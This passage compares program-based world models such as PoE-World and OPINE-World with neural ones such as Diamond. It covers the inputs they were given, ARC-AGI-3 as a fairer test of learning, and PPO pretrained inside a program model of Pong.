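PoE-World also had help with its inputs, which were lists of objects with their positions and speeds. Piriyakulkij and colleagues had to repair the object detector by hand for each game, so they tested only two games, whereas PSDRL learned from raw screens on 55. OneLife received a complete description of the game state, and its exploring agent was told in general terms that survival games contain enemies and craftable tools. ARC-AGI-3 is a fairer test of learning, because its rules are unfamiliar and the agent sees only pixels, and the same language models scored almost nothing without OPINE-World. But its games are deterministic, and Courtis and colleagues state that OPINE-World would need substantial changes to handle random or continuous environments.

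The evidence favors neural methods for robots and other continuous systems, and they also do better in games when data are plentiful. But more data does not correct every kind of mistake. Piriyakulkij and colleagues note that Diamond, a neural model trained on almost 100 hours of play, still generated scenes in which the player walked through a wall. A fair test would give a neural model the same object lists and demonstrations as the programs, in a game with invented rules that no language model could have read about.

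An agent can also combine a program as its world model with a neural network as its policy. Piriyakulkij and colleagues trained PPO inside PoE-World's model of Pong before training it on the real game. PPO then needed 200,000 steps in the real game to beat a random player, compared with a million without the pretraining.
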